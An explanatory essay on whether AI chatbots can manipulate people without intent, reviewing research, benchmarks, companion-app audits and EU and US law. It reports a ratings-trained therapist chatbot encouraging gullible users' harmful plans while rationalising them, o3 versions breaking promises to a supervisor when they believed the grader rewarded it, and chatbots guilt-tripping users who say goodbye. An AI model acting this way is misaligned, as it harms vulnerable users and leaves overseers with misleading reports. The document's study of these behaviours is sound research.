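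Henry Ashton, one of Carroll's co-authors, draws on criminal law and defines intended results. On his most basic definition, a system intends a result of its action if:

- it had alternatives;
- it is capable of observing when the result occurs;
- it foresees that the action will cause the result; and
- the result benefits it.

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed another definition in 2024 that helps separate a system's aims from the side effects of its actions. Roughly, a system acts in order to bring about an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would remove its reason for preferring the action. Suppose a companion app pleads with a user to stay for another ten minutes. If the app would be just as ready to send a plain reply when the user was certain to stay whatever it wrote, it was pleading in order to keep the user there. If it would still prefer to plead, it must have some other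 aim, or no aim at all.

One objection to these definitions is that they attribute intent too easily. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's conditions, a system that always takes the action it rates highest would intend everything it does whenever it has a choice. Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, even a thermostat could count as having intent, since someone with enough imagination could interpret it as planning to warm the room.

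A test from Kenton and colleagues, which Carroll and colleagues also discuss, handles the thermostat fairly well. Kenton's team define agents roughly as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. If an electrician rewired the heating so that the thermostat's "on" signal turned it off, the thermostat would keep sending the same signal as the house got colder. A system that intended to warm the house would switch to the other signal once it could detect the change. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that uses guilt in order to keep people talking should stop using it on someone who leaves sooner when they feel guilty.

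The other objection is that nobody can check the conditions. The definitions by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and by Ashton depend on what a system expects and values, and researchers cannot read these directly from a language model. Carroll and colleagues hope that studying models' internal workings will help. They cite evidence that a language model trained only on transcripts of a board game learned to represent the state of the board. But the state of a board is much simpler than a chatbot's expectations, if it has any, of how a lonely person will react to a message.

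Knowing the reward used in training doesn't solve this problem either, because a model rewarded for approval may pursue approval, or it may only have learned habits that earned approval during training.

### Four cases

The accounts lead to different conclusions about particular cases. In all four below, the message exploits a weakness in someone's reasoning, and no human wanted it to.

- **Random output.** An untrained model produces words at random and, by an absurdly unlikely chance, writes a perfect guilt trip.
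- **Imitation.** A base model continues a conversation with a tearful plea not to leave, because the text it learned from contains many such pleas.
- **Learned exploitation.** The simulated therapist encourages a gullible user's harmful plan, because training on ratings made such replies more likely.
- **Means to a task.** A user asks an AI agent to book a family holiday by midnight, then hesitates over the payment. The agent writes that the children will never forget being let down, because it expects this to get the booking finished.

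The first six rows of the table contain verdicts on whether there was manipulation, and the last four on whether the system had a functional intent to influence the person.

| What the account looks for | Random output | Imitation | Learned exploitation | Means to a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A conscious intention to influence | No | No | No | No |
| An aim and recklessness about the means | No | Only if the developer was reckless | Only if the developer was reckless | Only if the developer was reckless |
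| An aim and no care for reasons | No | Probably not | Yes, if a learned tendency counts as an aim | Yes, if the task counts as the agent's aim |
| Influence that exploits a weakness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, where the influence is there because it works | No | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| An injustice that explains what the user did | Unlikely | Possibly | Probably | Possibly |
| Reasoning or planning about an objective | No | Probably not | Unclear | Yes |
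| An action that the system expects to be best | No | It may intend the text, but not its effect | Yes, if it values approval | Yes |
| A result that it foresees, can observe and benefits from | No | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| An action it would have no reason to prefer if the outcome were certain | No | No | Not known | Yes, if it would drop the pressure once payment was certain |

Of the accounts of manipulation that don't require intent, only the simplest counts the random guilt trip as manipulation. Calling it manipulation seems wrong, although the recipient might feel just as guilty as if a human had written the message.

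Manipulative language that a model learned by imitation is harder to judge. During pre-training, the model is scored on predicting the next word of existing text, so its effect on a reader doesn't change its score. It is like a parrot that learned to say "you never loved me" from a previous owner. The comparison may not hold for capable models, because predicting what a manipulative character would say next can require working out what that character wants from the listener. The model might then represent a manipulative plan without having adopted it. The judgment also changes if a company notices that the plea keeps people talking and retains it for that reason.

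Applying Ashton's conditions to the therapy case raises the question of whether the chatbot expected the user's approval. Each conversation lasted one turn, so the chatbot never saw how the user took its reply. The ratings went to the training process, which then adjusted the chatbot. The chatbot may have expected approval and acted to get it. Or training may simply have made it more likely to produce harmful replies to people described as gullible, without the chatbot having any expectation about how they would respond.

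The holiday agent comes closest to a human manipulator. It picks a tactic for its expected effect, can see whether the user pays, and can try something else if they don't. But I have described it as planning, and someone would have to show that a real agent does. Akbulut and colleagues' goal-only arm is only partial evidence, because the task itself was to influence someone covertly.

### What models write about their reasons

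Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Williams and colleagues used this to look for signs of what their simulated therapist was trying to do. They took a version trained with a mix of users, 10% of them exploitable, and gave it a private space to reason in. They then compared what it wrote there about two copies of the same user, one with exploitable traits and one without.

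In its reasoning, the chatbot almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. It did so even in situations the researchers wrote to make that justification as hard as possible, and it sometimes misread the situation to reach it. It was often willing to manipulate or deceive users, supposedly for their own benefit, but didn't mention this in its messages to them. It rarely stated a harmful motive without mentioning the user's welfare, and it almost never reasoned its way out of giving the harmful reply.

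If these traces are accurate, the chatbot resembles Mike, who thinks his daughter ought to feel guilty. It would have functional intent, and it would apparently be trying to help.

There are good reasons to doubt that a model's written reasoning is accurate. Williams and colleagues cite earlier findings that it can fail to reflect what produced the model's answer. Their training rewarded only the chatbot's replies, without any written reasoning, yet when the chatbot did write out its reasoning, that reasoning had shifted to support whatever training had rewarded. They call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL stands for reinforcement learning), by analogy with people who build elaborate arguments for what they already want to do.

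When the researchers asked the chatbot about its harmful replies, it also tended to describe them as harmless. When they confronted it about treating users differently, it either refused to continue or "admitted" to tailoring its responses. Williams and colleagues speculate that it had learned the excuses it gave users and repeated them in its private reasoning, but they decline to draw firm conclusions about its intent.

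The traces are therefore equally weak evidence of a kind motive and a sinister one. They do show that a developer monitoring the chatbot by reading its reasoning would find a lot of apparent concern for the user alongside the harmful advice.

### Changing what a model believes

Researchers can avoid relying on a model's account of itself by changing what it believes and seeing whether its behaviour changes too. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of training. They were studying reward-seeking, which is how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's work.

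The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership wanted the task finished. The researchers used documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the statement or recognise a test.

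Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish a programming task. Late in training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finished tasks broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. Earlier in training, the rates were 40% and 24%. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports a similar pattern in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

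The late version therefore kept or broke its word largely according to which choice it predicted would score well. This comes close to meeting definitions of functional intent, since changing the expected result of an action changed whether the model took it. The behavior is also hard to explain as imitation, because the researchers kept the documents focused on what the authorities reward and not on how AI models behave. To check the method, they trained other models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

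The experiment also supports the doubts about written reasoning. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late versions mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. They seem to have acted, at least sometimes, on a belief about the grader that they didn't write down.

These results are limited evidence about manipulation. The versions of o3 had not received safety training, so they were not the model the public used. Both sets of invented documents lowered the early version's rate of broken promises, so they may have made honesty more prominent in general. The model was also deceiving a supervisor about a programming task, which is different from exploiting a user's loneliness or guilt.

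Højmark and colleagues also warn that reward-seeking can depend on the setting. They suggest a model might follow simple habits for satisfying users in ordinary chat, but reason explicitly about graders when working as an agent on tasks like those in its training. If so, the simulated therapist may have had no aim, even though the same kind of model would have one when booking a holiday.

The method in *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* could help to find out. In an online discussion, one of the researchers agreed that it might measure sycophancy, but said the team had done little to explore other uses. Someone could teach one copy of the simulated therapist that gullible users give high ratings for encouragement, and another that they give high ratings for frank warnings. If only the first copy encouraged harmful plans, it would be choosing its replies for their effect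 on ratings. If both did, the behaviour would look more like a habit.

### What follows if a system has an aim

The sceptical argument holds for random output and probably for simple imitation, but it is much weaker for a system that chooses a tactic because it expects the tactic to work on someone. The example of Mike suggests that a manipulator needs an aim but not an intention to manipulate. The late version of o3 acted as if it had an aim that its developers didn't want.

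The simulated therapist falls in between, since its training selected harmful replies for their effect on users, but nobody knows whether the chatbot itself chose them for that effect. I think "manipulation" is a reasonable word for what it does, because the replies exploit people's weaknesses and were selected because they worked. Someone who reserves the word for conscious beings can call it manipulative influence without a manipulator. Neither description excuses the company, and Carroll and colleagues say explicitly that ascribing intent to a system does not absolve its designers of responsibility for making it safe.

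In practice, whether the system has an aim matters more than whether the word "manipulation" applies, because it affects what happens when developers block a tactic. If a chatbot pleads with users out of habit, training it not to plead may be enough. If it pleads to stop them from leaving, it has a reason to try another tactic, and it could do so in its next message without further training.

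## How can an investigator tell which source produced a manipulative behaviour?

A guilt trip reads the same whether a manager asked for it, users' ratings rewarded it or the model picked it up from romantic fiction. Asking the chatbot doesn't help much, because chatbots often make up explanations for their own behaviour.

Even agreeing on which replies are manipulative is hard. For *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, two researchers separately labelled 100 replies from an adviser with a hidden agenda. Their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A language model that labelled the same replies agreed with them barely more than expected by chance. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, found more generally that automated detectors of hidden intentions become unreliable when manipulation is rare and its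 type isn't specified in advance.

An investigator has to either change one possible cause at a time and see whether the behaviour changes, or find out what the company did.

### Tests that separate the routes

| Test | What a positive result suggests | Can an outsider run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or change the system prompt | The behaviour depends on the instructions | Only on a model they can reach directly, and only if they know the prompt |
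| Compare the model before and after feedback training | Ratings taught or strengthened the behaviour | Yes, for open models whose developers released both versions |
| Add or remove signs that the user is vulnerable | The system treats vulnerable users differently | Yes, with invented users |
| Change whose money is at stake | The advice follows the money | Partly, since sponsors and commissions may be secret |
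| Compare products with different revenue models | Commercial pressure plays a part | Yes, but there are few products to compare |
| Read internal metrics and launch decisions | The company selected for the behaviour, or knew of it | No, unless the company, a court or a leak makes them public |

Each test can mislead. Suppose a companion app's prompt describes a devoted girlfriend, and the app stops pleading with users to stay once someone deletes that description. The description was necessary for the pleas, but it never mentioned guilt, so the model must have learned elsewhere that devoted girlfriends make people feel guilty. Running the same prompt on several models would show how much the behaviour depends on each model's training. Outsiders can try this with Grok's prompts, which xAI publishes, but most operators keep theirs private.

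Comparing releases is harder than it looks. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) studied six months of posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum and found that ordinary users already compare releases. One user recalled that the April release of GPT-4o was objective and that versions after May agreed with everything. This nearly reverses OpenAI's account, in which the company released the sycophantic update in late April and soon withdrew it.

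Saved transcripts would be more reliable than memory, but companies usually change several things between releases. Isolating the effect of ratings requires training two versions that differ only in whether the ratings were used in training, and for a commercial chatbot only the developer can do that.

Outsiders can more easily test whether a chatbot treats vulnerable users differently. They can open pairs of accounts that differ in a few sentences, such as a mention of a recent divorce, and ask both the same questions. Some of the Reddit users similarly pretended to be someone else, or proposed a deliberately bad business idea to see if ChatGPT would object. A difference between the accounts doesn't prove that training on ratings taught the chatbot to target people, because a model that imitates human conversation will also answer a sad person differently. The test also needs many accounts.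 If a chatbot manipulates one vulnerable user in 50, an auditor with 100 accounts posing as vulnerable users has a 13% chance of seeing no case.

To test for a commercial motive, an investigator keeps the product the same and changes who profits, as Salvi and colleagues did by choosing the sponsored books at random. Outsiders can't reassign real sponsors, but they can record a chatbot's recommendations before and after a company announces an advertising deal. They could also check whether a companion app's pleas are as insistent when users have already paid for a year.

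The most useful records would be dated copies of the prompts, the examples and rewards used in training, and the results of live tests, including those of rejected versions. If staff chose a clingier version because more people came back the next day, the records would show it. They might also show whether anyone had read the replies. OpenAI's account of its April update is valuable for this reason, although the company chose what to include.

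An app's interface can be better evidence of intent than its conversations. *Playing Games with My Heart* recorded five companion apps, annotated their screens by hand, and found many dark patterns and game-like features. A language model may produce a guilt trip that nobody planned, but someone has to design, or at least approve, a reward for logging in seven days in a row.

### Guilt-laden replies to goodbyes

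De Freitas and colleagues found manipulative replies to farewells on five of six companion apps, at rates from 13.5% to 59%. They write that some platforms "actively exploit" farewells, but leave open whether the replies come from optimisation, prompting or fine-tuning, and whether designers know how common the replies are.

The four likeliest causes make different predictions.

| Possible cause | What it predicts | What would settle it |
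|---|---|---|
| A written instruction | Many kinds of character plead, often in similar ways, and stop when the instruction is gone | The app's prompts and fine-tuning guidelines |
| Training on ratings | The app favours tactics that users like, and uses them more after training | Versions from before and after that training |
| Selection by retention metrics | The app favours tactics that keep people or bring them back, and uses them more with successive launches | Results of live tests and the reasons for each launch |
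| Imitation of role-play text | Clingy characters plead and easygoing ones don't, even on a model outside the app | The same characters on a model without the app's prompt or training |

The published evidence can rule out some versions of these explanations. The researchers used a new profile or a fresh conversation each time, so the apps had no history they could use to single out vulnerable people. No app pleaded in more than 59% of cases, so an instruction to plead at every goodbye is also unlikely, unless the models often ignored it. A vaguer instruction, or one that applied only to some characters, would still fit the evidence.

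Clingy characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai could explain much of the difference between apps. But Replika offers only one companion and still gave manipulative replies 31% of the time, so the cause there must be something in that companion's design or in the underlying model.

Training on user ratings explains the behaviour less well. About a third of the manipulative replies either pleaded neediness or described physical restraint, and in a later experiment both tactics made people much more inclined to quit. Training on ratings from people like these should have discouraged both. When Meta trained a chatbot on heart reactions, the chatbot learned to say goodbye affectionately and let people go. But someone who chooses a possessive character may enjoy being held back, and nobody has published ratings from such users.

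Retention metrics are harder to assess because there is more than one kind. If a company selects for long sessions, we would expect its chatbot to try to delay the goodbye. If it selects for return visits, the chatbot might do better to let the user go and give them a reason to come back. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, one participant's companion told him to enjoy his day at school and said it wanted to hear about it that night. Other participants described companions that followed every message with another question. An audit that covered only farewells would miss both habits, though a friendly person might do the same things.

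The audit gives little support for a simple link between advertising and manipulation. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai showed advertisements, which earn more when people stay longer, while Replika and Character.ai did not. Two of the three apps with advertisements had the highest rates of manipulation among the five, but the third had the lowest. All five sold premium extras, so they all had some reason to keep users.

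Imitation best explains the style of some replies. In one, the chatbot wrote that it grabbed the user by the arm, and put the action between asterisks, as people do in online role-play. A model trained on such text could produce this even if nobody at the company asked for it. The company would still bear some responsibility, because it chose the model and the training examples and could have tested how its characters say goodbye.

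Flourish, the wellness app, produced no manipulative replies in 200 attempts. If its true rate were 1.5% or higher, this would happen less than 5% of the time, so luck is unlikely to explain it. Its developers may have told it to say goodbye politely, trained it on different examples or given it a less romantic character. Any of these would show that design matters, but not that anyone told the other apps to plead with users to stay, because the pleas can also appear when a company fails to prevent them.

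My best guess is that the models imitated clingy characters and the companies either didn't notice or didn't mind. The evidence for this is thin, but outsiders could strengthen it with a simple test. They could write two characters, a possessive partner and an easygoing study companion, put both on every app that accepts users' characters, and give the same descriptions to an open model outside any app. If the possessive partner pleads everywhere and the study companion never does, imitation is probably enough to explain the pleas. If the study companion pleads on only one app, something about that app is responsible, and investigators would need its records to find out what.

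### What benchmarks measure

Benchmarks give many models the same test, so they are good for comparing models but less useful for finding causes. For *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 660 prompts, with a language model's help, to draw out six kinds of behaviour, including favouring the developer's own products, sycophancy, and "user retention", which here means trying to befriend the user. They sent each prompt once to each of 14 models, and three of those models judged the replies.

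On average, 48% of replies showed the behaviour the prompt was meant to elicit, with rates for individual models ranging from 30% to 61%. Sycophancy was the least common behaviour, at 13%. User retention appeared in 77% of the relevant replies and in 97% of those from Meta's Llama 3 70B.

The researchers designed the prompts to provoke manipulative behaviour, so these figures don't estimate how often chatbots manipulate people in ordinary use. One of the six categories, harmful generation, also includes giving advice on committing crimes, which need not manipulate the user. The benchmark uses only one reply per prompt, so it can't detect pressure that builds over a conversation.

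DarkBench helps to exclude one cause, an operator's instructions, because the researchers sent the prompts without a product's system prompt. For the same reason, the results don't show how finished products behave. Kran and colleagues acknowledge that they could not systematically test the private prompts of commercial chatbots.

DarkBench goes too far when it concludes that some models are "explicitly designed to favor their developers' products". GPT-4 showed this bias in 64% of the relevant replies and Mistral 7B in 1%, but a model might favour its maker because of its training data. The benchmark measured what the models wrote, and the researchers had no design documents that could show why the models wrote it.

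*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in longer conversations, using 1,000 four-turn scenarios such as choosing a career or seeking comfort. GPT-4o played the user, and a version of GPT-4o scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of 150, significantly more than the other nine models.

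The prompts in the paper's appendix gave every model a "hidden KPI", or performance target, along with a description of the user's weaknesses and an order never to mention the target. The judge had instructions to look for subtle manipulation and not to give a zero lightly. CogManip's scores therefore measure how models pursue a covert goal that someone has given them, but not how often they would manipulate people without one.

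Yue and colleagues also tried changing the instructions for two models, which is the first test in the table above. When they told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its score for fostering dependence fell by 1.41 points and its score for emotional blackmail fell by 1.03. When they told it to push for particular outcomes, the two scores rose by 0.70 and 0.36. GPT-5.4 had about the same effect on the simulated user under either instruction. An investigator therefore can't judge a prompt's effect without knowing which model received it.

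Simulated users make such experiments cheap and spare real people the harm, but they limit what the results can show. Yue and colleagues report that models with higher manipulation scores left users less able to keep their own judgement (correlation −0.89). The simulated users had instructions to waver 30–60% of the time when the chatbot hit one of their weaknesses, so part of this effect was built in. The same judge gave both scores, and it may have rated users as less able to keep their own judgement simply because the conversation contained a lot of manipulation. Human annotators agreed with the judge only moderately about how manipulative the conversations were (correlation 0.46).

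Other benchmarks check for specific phrases. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asks a judge to flag cliffhangers and attempts to make the user feel guilty for being away, such as "I thought you forgot about me". The judge also flags offers to be always available, which a mental-health service might make for good reasons. Criteria like these could help an auditor compare thousands of replies before and after an update, but the auditor would still need to know what the update changed.

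### Warning users during the conversation

Users can't run most of these tests during a conversation, so researchers have tried warning them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, an interface that names an adviser's tactics and hidden incentive cut the average shift towards the adviser's harmful view from 15.3 points out of 100 to 3.3.

People who saw the warnings challenged the adviser's intentions in fewer than 5% of their messages. They argued with what it said in 28% and did not push back at all in about 40%. The warnings lowered their opinion of the adviser's ethics more than their willingness to follow its advice.

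Before each reply, the adviser wrote down its tactic and incentive, and the interface based its warnings on this plan, which no real user would have. The researchers chose this method after the language model they had tried as a detector did not agree with human judgements. The 78% is therefore closer to what warnings might achieve if the company's instructions were open to inspection than to what a browser extension could do now.

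Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a tool without that advantage. Their AI Watchdog, the barking dog described earlier, used a separate language model that read only the conversation. They compared four versions of the tool against no warning, with 30 people in each group.

| Version | How often people followed the chatbot's steering |
|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
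| Briefing beforehand and a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warning during the chat that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning during the chat that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warning made a statistically significant difference. The researchers had expected the version with a written reply to work best, but the groups were too small to show that it was worse than the dismissible one.

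Across all five groups, 80% of participants flagged no manipulative messages. In the group with dismissible warnings, warnings also appeared for about four of the 18 messages meant to be harmless. Some of the benefit may have come from general caution, which could also make people reject good advice.

In both experiments, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to manipulate people, so they knew what the warnings should reveal. A chatbot that had learned to guilt-trip people from ratings might have no written plan for a tool like DISARM to display. AI Watchdog could still flag the guilt trip, but it could not identify its source.

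## Who is responsible when the manipulation was not intended?

Suppose a company trains a wellness chatbot on users' thumbs-up clicks, and the chatbot learns to encourage gullible users in harmful plans, as the simulated therapist in Williams and colleagues' study did. A man with a heart condition tells it he wants to stop taking his tablets. The chatbot calls this brave, he stops, and two weeks later he is in hospital. Nobody at the company intended this, and the chatbot had done well on standard safety tests.

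Whether a company is liable depends partly on which law applies. Some laws require proof that the company meant to manipulate people. Others require only proof that it should have foreseen the harm, or that its product caused it.

### Purpose, foresight and effect

Krook explains indirect intent with an example from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. A hunter shoots at a deer, knowing that he is also likely to hit King William II. He directly intends to hit the deer and indirectly intends to hit the king. If he hadn't noticed the king but should have, he would only be negligent. Under strict liability, he would be responsible for hitting the king however careful he had been.

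| What the rule requires | Is the wellness company liable? |
|---|---|
| Purpose: it wanted to manipulate users | No |
| Knowledge: it knew that manipulation was likely | Only if tests, complaints or research had alerted its staff |
| Foreseeability: a careful company would have expected the harm and guarded against it | Probably |
| Effect: its product caused the harm | Yes, if the man would otherwise have kept taking his tablets |

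A careful company should foresee more as research advances. In 2022, the wellness company could have argued that few people expected ratings to have this result. That argument is much weaker now that Williams and colleagues have published their experiments and OpenAI has explained what went wrong with its April 2025 update. The company's good test results don't help it much either, because the same experiments showed that standard tests can miss this behaviour.

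### The EU's ban, clause by clause

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. In guidelines published that month, the European Commission says the ban applies only when four conditions are all met.

The first is that someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. This covers both the company that supplies a chatbot and a business that deploys it.

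Second, the system must use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Subliminal techniques include images shown too briefly to notice. The wellness chatbot encouraged the man in plain text, so the ban applies only if its technique was purposefully manipulative or deceptive.

The Commission's guidelines say that "purposefully" manipulative techniques can include ones no human intended, although the word seems to rule out accidents. The guidelines cover techniques that "are designed or objectively aim to" influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy. One example is a system that learns to manipulate because it can game human feedback. Manipulation that is "merely incidental" doesn't count, as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The wellness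 chatbot's replies would be hard to call incidental, since training selected them for their effect on users.

The third condition is that the technique has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour. It must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The words "or the effect" mean that a regulator doesn't have to prove anyone intended the distortion. But the regulator does need a plausible causal link between the technique and the decision, which is hard to show here because the man already wanted to stop his tablets before he spoke to the chatbot.

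Regulators normally judge the effect on an average member of the group the system targets. That could hide the harm if a chatbot gives 98% of its users sound advice and manipulates the rest. The guidelines partly deal with this by letting regulators consider particular individuals when the manipulation is highly personalised.

Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and it can build up over time. A stay in hospital would probably qualify, but three extra minutes with a companion app would not. Under the guidelines, regulators should also consider whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it, so in practice the ban depends on foreseeability as well as effects.

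The guidelines contain an example very close to the wellness company's case. In it, a well-being chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes them into dangerous habits, such as exercising hard without rest or water, which could lead to a heart attack. The Commission considers this chatbot illegal if the provider failed to take appropriate precautions, even if the provider never intended the behaviour. On this reading, the wellness company's best defence is to show what it did to prevent the harm.

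A related ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It would not protect someone who is merely gullible. The guidelines also exclude loneliness, though exploiting it may still fall under the ban on manipulation.

### Is "purposefully" too unclear?

Several critics think the wording makes the ban too weak. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) interprets "purposefully" as requiring absolute proof of a manipulative purpose, and concludes that the Act misses chatbots that mislead people by sounding plausible. Krook also says the word sets an exceptionally high bar, but he argues that the Act treats a foreseeable outcome as an intended one, which he finds circular.

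*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) objects that the word "purposefully" attributes a guilty mind to a statistical process. Regulators might then look for intent in the system, its provider and the business deploying it. The paper argues that they should instead establish what outputs the system produced and who configured it.

The Commission's guidelines answer much of this criticism, but they are not binding, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*. The guidelines also say that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are high. A court could decide that "or the effect" applies only to the distortion of behaviour, and that someone must have deliberately chosen the manipulative technique. A company that deliberately made its chatbot flatter people would then be liable for harm it never wanted, but a company whose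 chatbot learned flattery from ratings might not be.

Clearer definitions would not necessarily make the ban easier to enforce. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, a commentary on a draft of the Act, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) proposed identifying purposefully manipulative techniques by incentive, intent and covertness. Regulators would look for a system that earns reward by aiming for an outcome through actions people are largely unaware of. They would have to show what the system was aiming for, which researchers could not establish even for the simulated therapist.

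Franklin and colleagues also wanted the ban to cover changes to people's preferences, because a system can change what someone wants long before they act on it. The final text still refers to behaviour, although the Commission considers effects on opinions and beliefs when it assesses whether someone's decision-making was impaired.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 to add two bans, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material and on systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. Both took effect on 2 December. According to *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), an article by the Irish law firm William Fry, a provider breaks the new rules if making such material is the system's intended purpose, or if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

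Legislators could write a ban on manipulation in the same way, which would remove the argument over "purposefully". The ban would still be harder to apply, because a forbidden image is easier to recognise than the point at which encouragement becomes manipulation.

Companies that break the ban on manipulation face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the EU's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems built into the largest platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most others. If the wellness company had built its chatbot on another developer's model, its case would normally go to a national authority.

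Developers of the most advanced models have a separate duty to address harmful manipulation as a large-scale risk. The AI Office has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). There seem to be no published decisions under the ban on manipulation yet, so it is unclear whether authorities and courts will follow the Commission's reading.

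### American consumer law

The United States has no general ban on manipulative AI, but federal law prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices, and the states have similar laws. Under federal law, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Neither test requires intent to mislead or injure.

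If the wellness company advertised its chatbot as safe for people with health problems, a regulator could call the advertising deceptive. The company might answer an unfairness claim by saying that the man could have asked his doctor, or by pointing to the users it had helped. The first answer is weaker if the chatbot had won his trust and he did not know that it favoured encouraging replies.

State attorneys general, who enforce these laws, have an advantage over injured users. They don't have to prove that any specific consumer suffered harm, according to *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* in the lawyer's newsletter theinnovationattorney. They can base a case on practices that affect the whole market, whereas the man in hospital has to show that the chatbot changed his decision.

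Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states followed on 14 October. The eight states allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe but designed it in ways that put children and other vulnerable people at risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). They also claim that OpenAI made the chatbot agreeable and engaging to earn users' trust (Report, *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users*, 2026). They want penalties and changes to how ChatGPT works. OpenAI has responded that it has introduced protections for different ages and will keep improving its safeguards (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*).

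Florida alleges something closer to deliberate manipulation. ArcaMax reports that the state accuses OpenAI of engineering ChatGPT to agree with users because longer conversations produce more data and more paying subscribers. In explaining its April 2025 update, OpenAI described a mistake in combining training signals, so the two sides disagree about purpose. But Florida may not need to win that argument. PPC Land lists ten counts in Florida's complaint, ranging from fraudulent misrepresentation to negligence and strict liability for a defective design. Fraud generally requires proof that a company knew its statements were false or was reckless about their truth, but a design can be defective even if no one intended harm.

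### Lawsuits over chatbot design

Users and their families can also bring product-liability claims, arguing that a chatbot's design was defective or that the company failed to warn them of its dangers. The first major case was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Google and the company behind Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. According to the lawsuit, he felt he had fallen in love with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. The Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) reports Garcia's allegation that the chatbot company neither alerted her nor offered him help when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

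The companies asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that Character.AI was a service and that product-liability law didn't apply. In May 2025, the court let the main claims go ahead. Moody's explains in *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* that the court distinguished defective features, such as the lack of age checks, from the ideas that the chatbots expressed. The court also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbots' output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

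Lawyers disagree about how much this ruling decided. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) states that the court found the chatbot to be a product. But Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, says that question is still open. The court assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, as courts do when considering a request to dismiss, and the parties settled before she had to prove them.

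The distinction between features and ideas is hard to apply to the wellness chatbot. A missing age check is clearly a feature, but an encouraging sentence harmed the man. His lawyers would have to argue that the defect was the chatbot's learned tendency to encourage people like him, and that the company created that tendency by choosing ratings as a reward. They could point to a version trained without those ratings as a safer alternative.

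A social media case gives this argument some support. In June 2026, a California judge upheld a jury's verdict that Meta and YouTube were liable for harm to a young user. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, the judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed her regardless of the content she saw. Meta expects to win on appeal. But separating an app's design from other people's posts is easier than separating a chatbot's tendency to agree from what it says.

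In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman after the death of their 16-year-old son. Adam had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later discussed suicide with it. His parents alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and given him detailed instructions, and that the company had put profit before children's safety.

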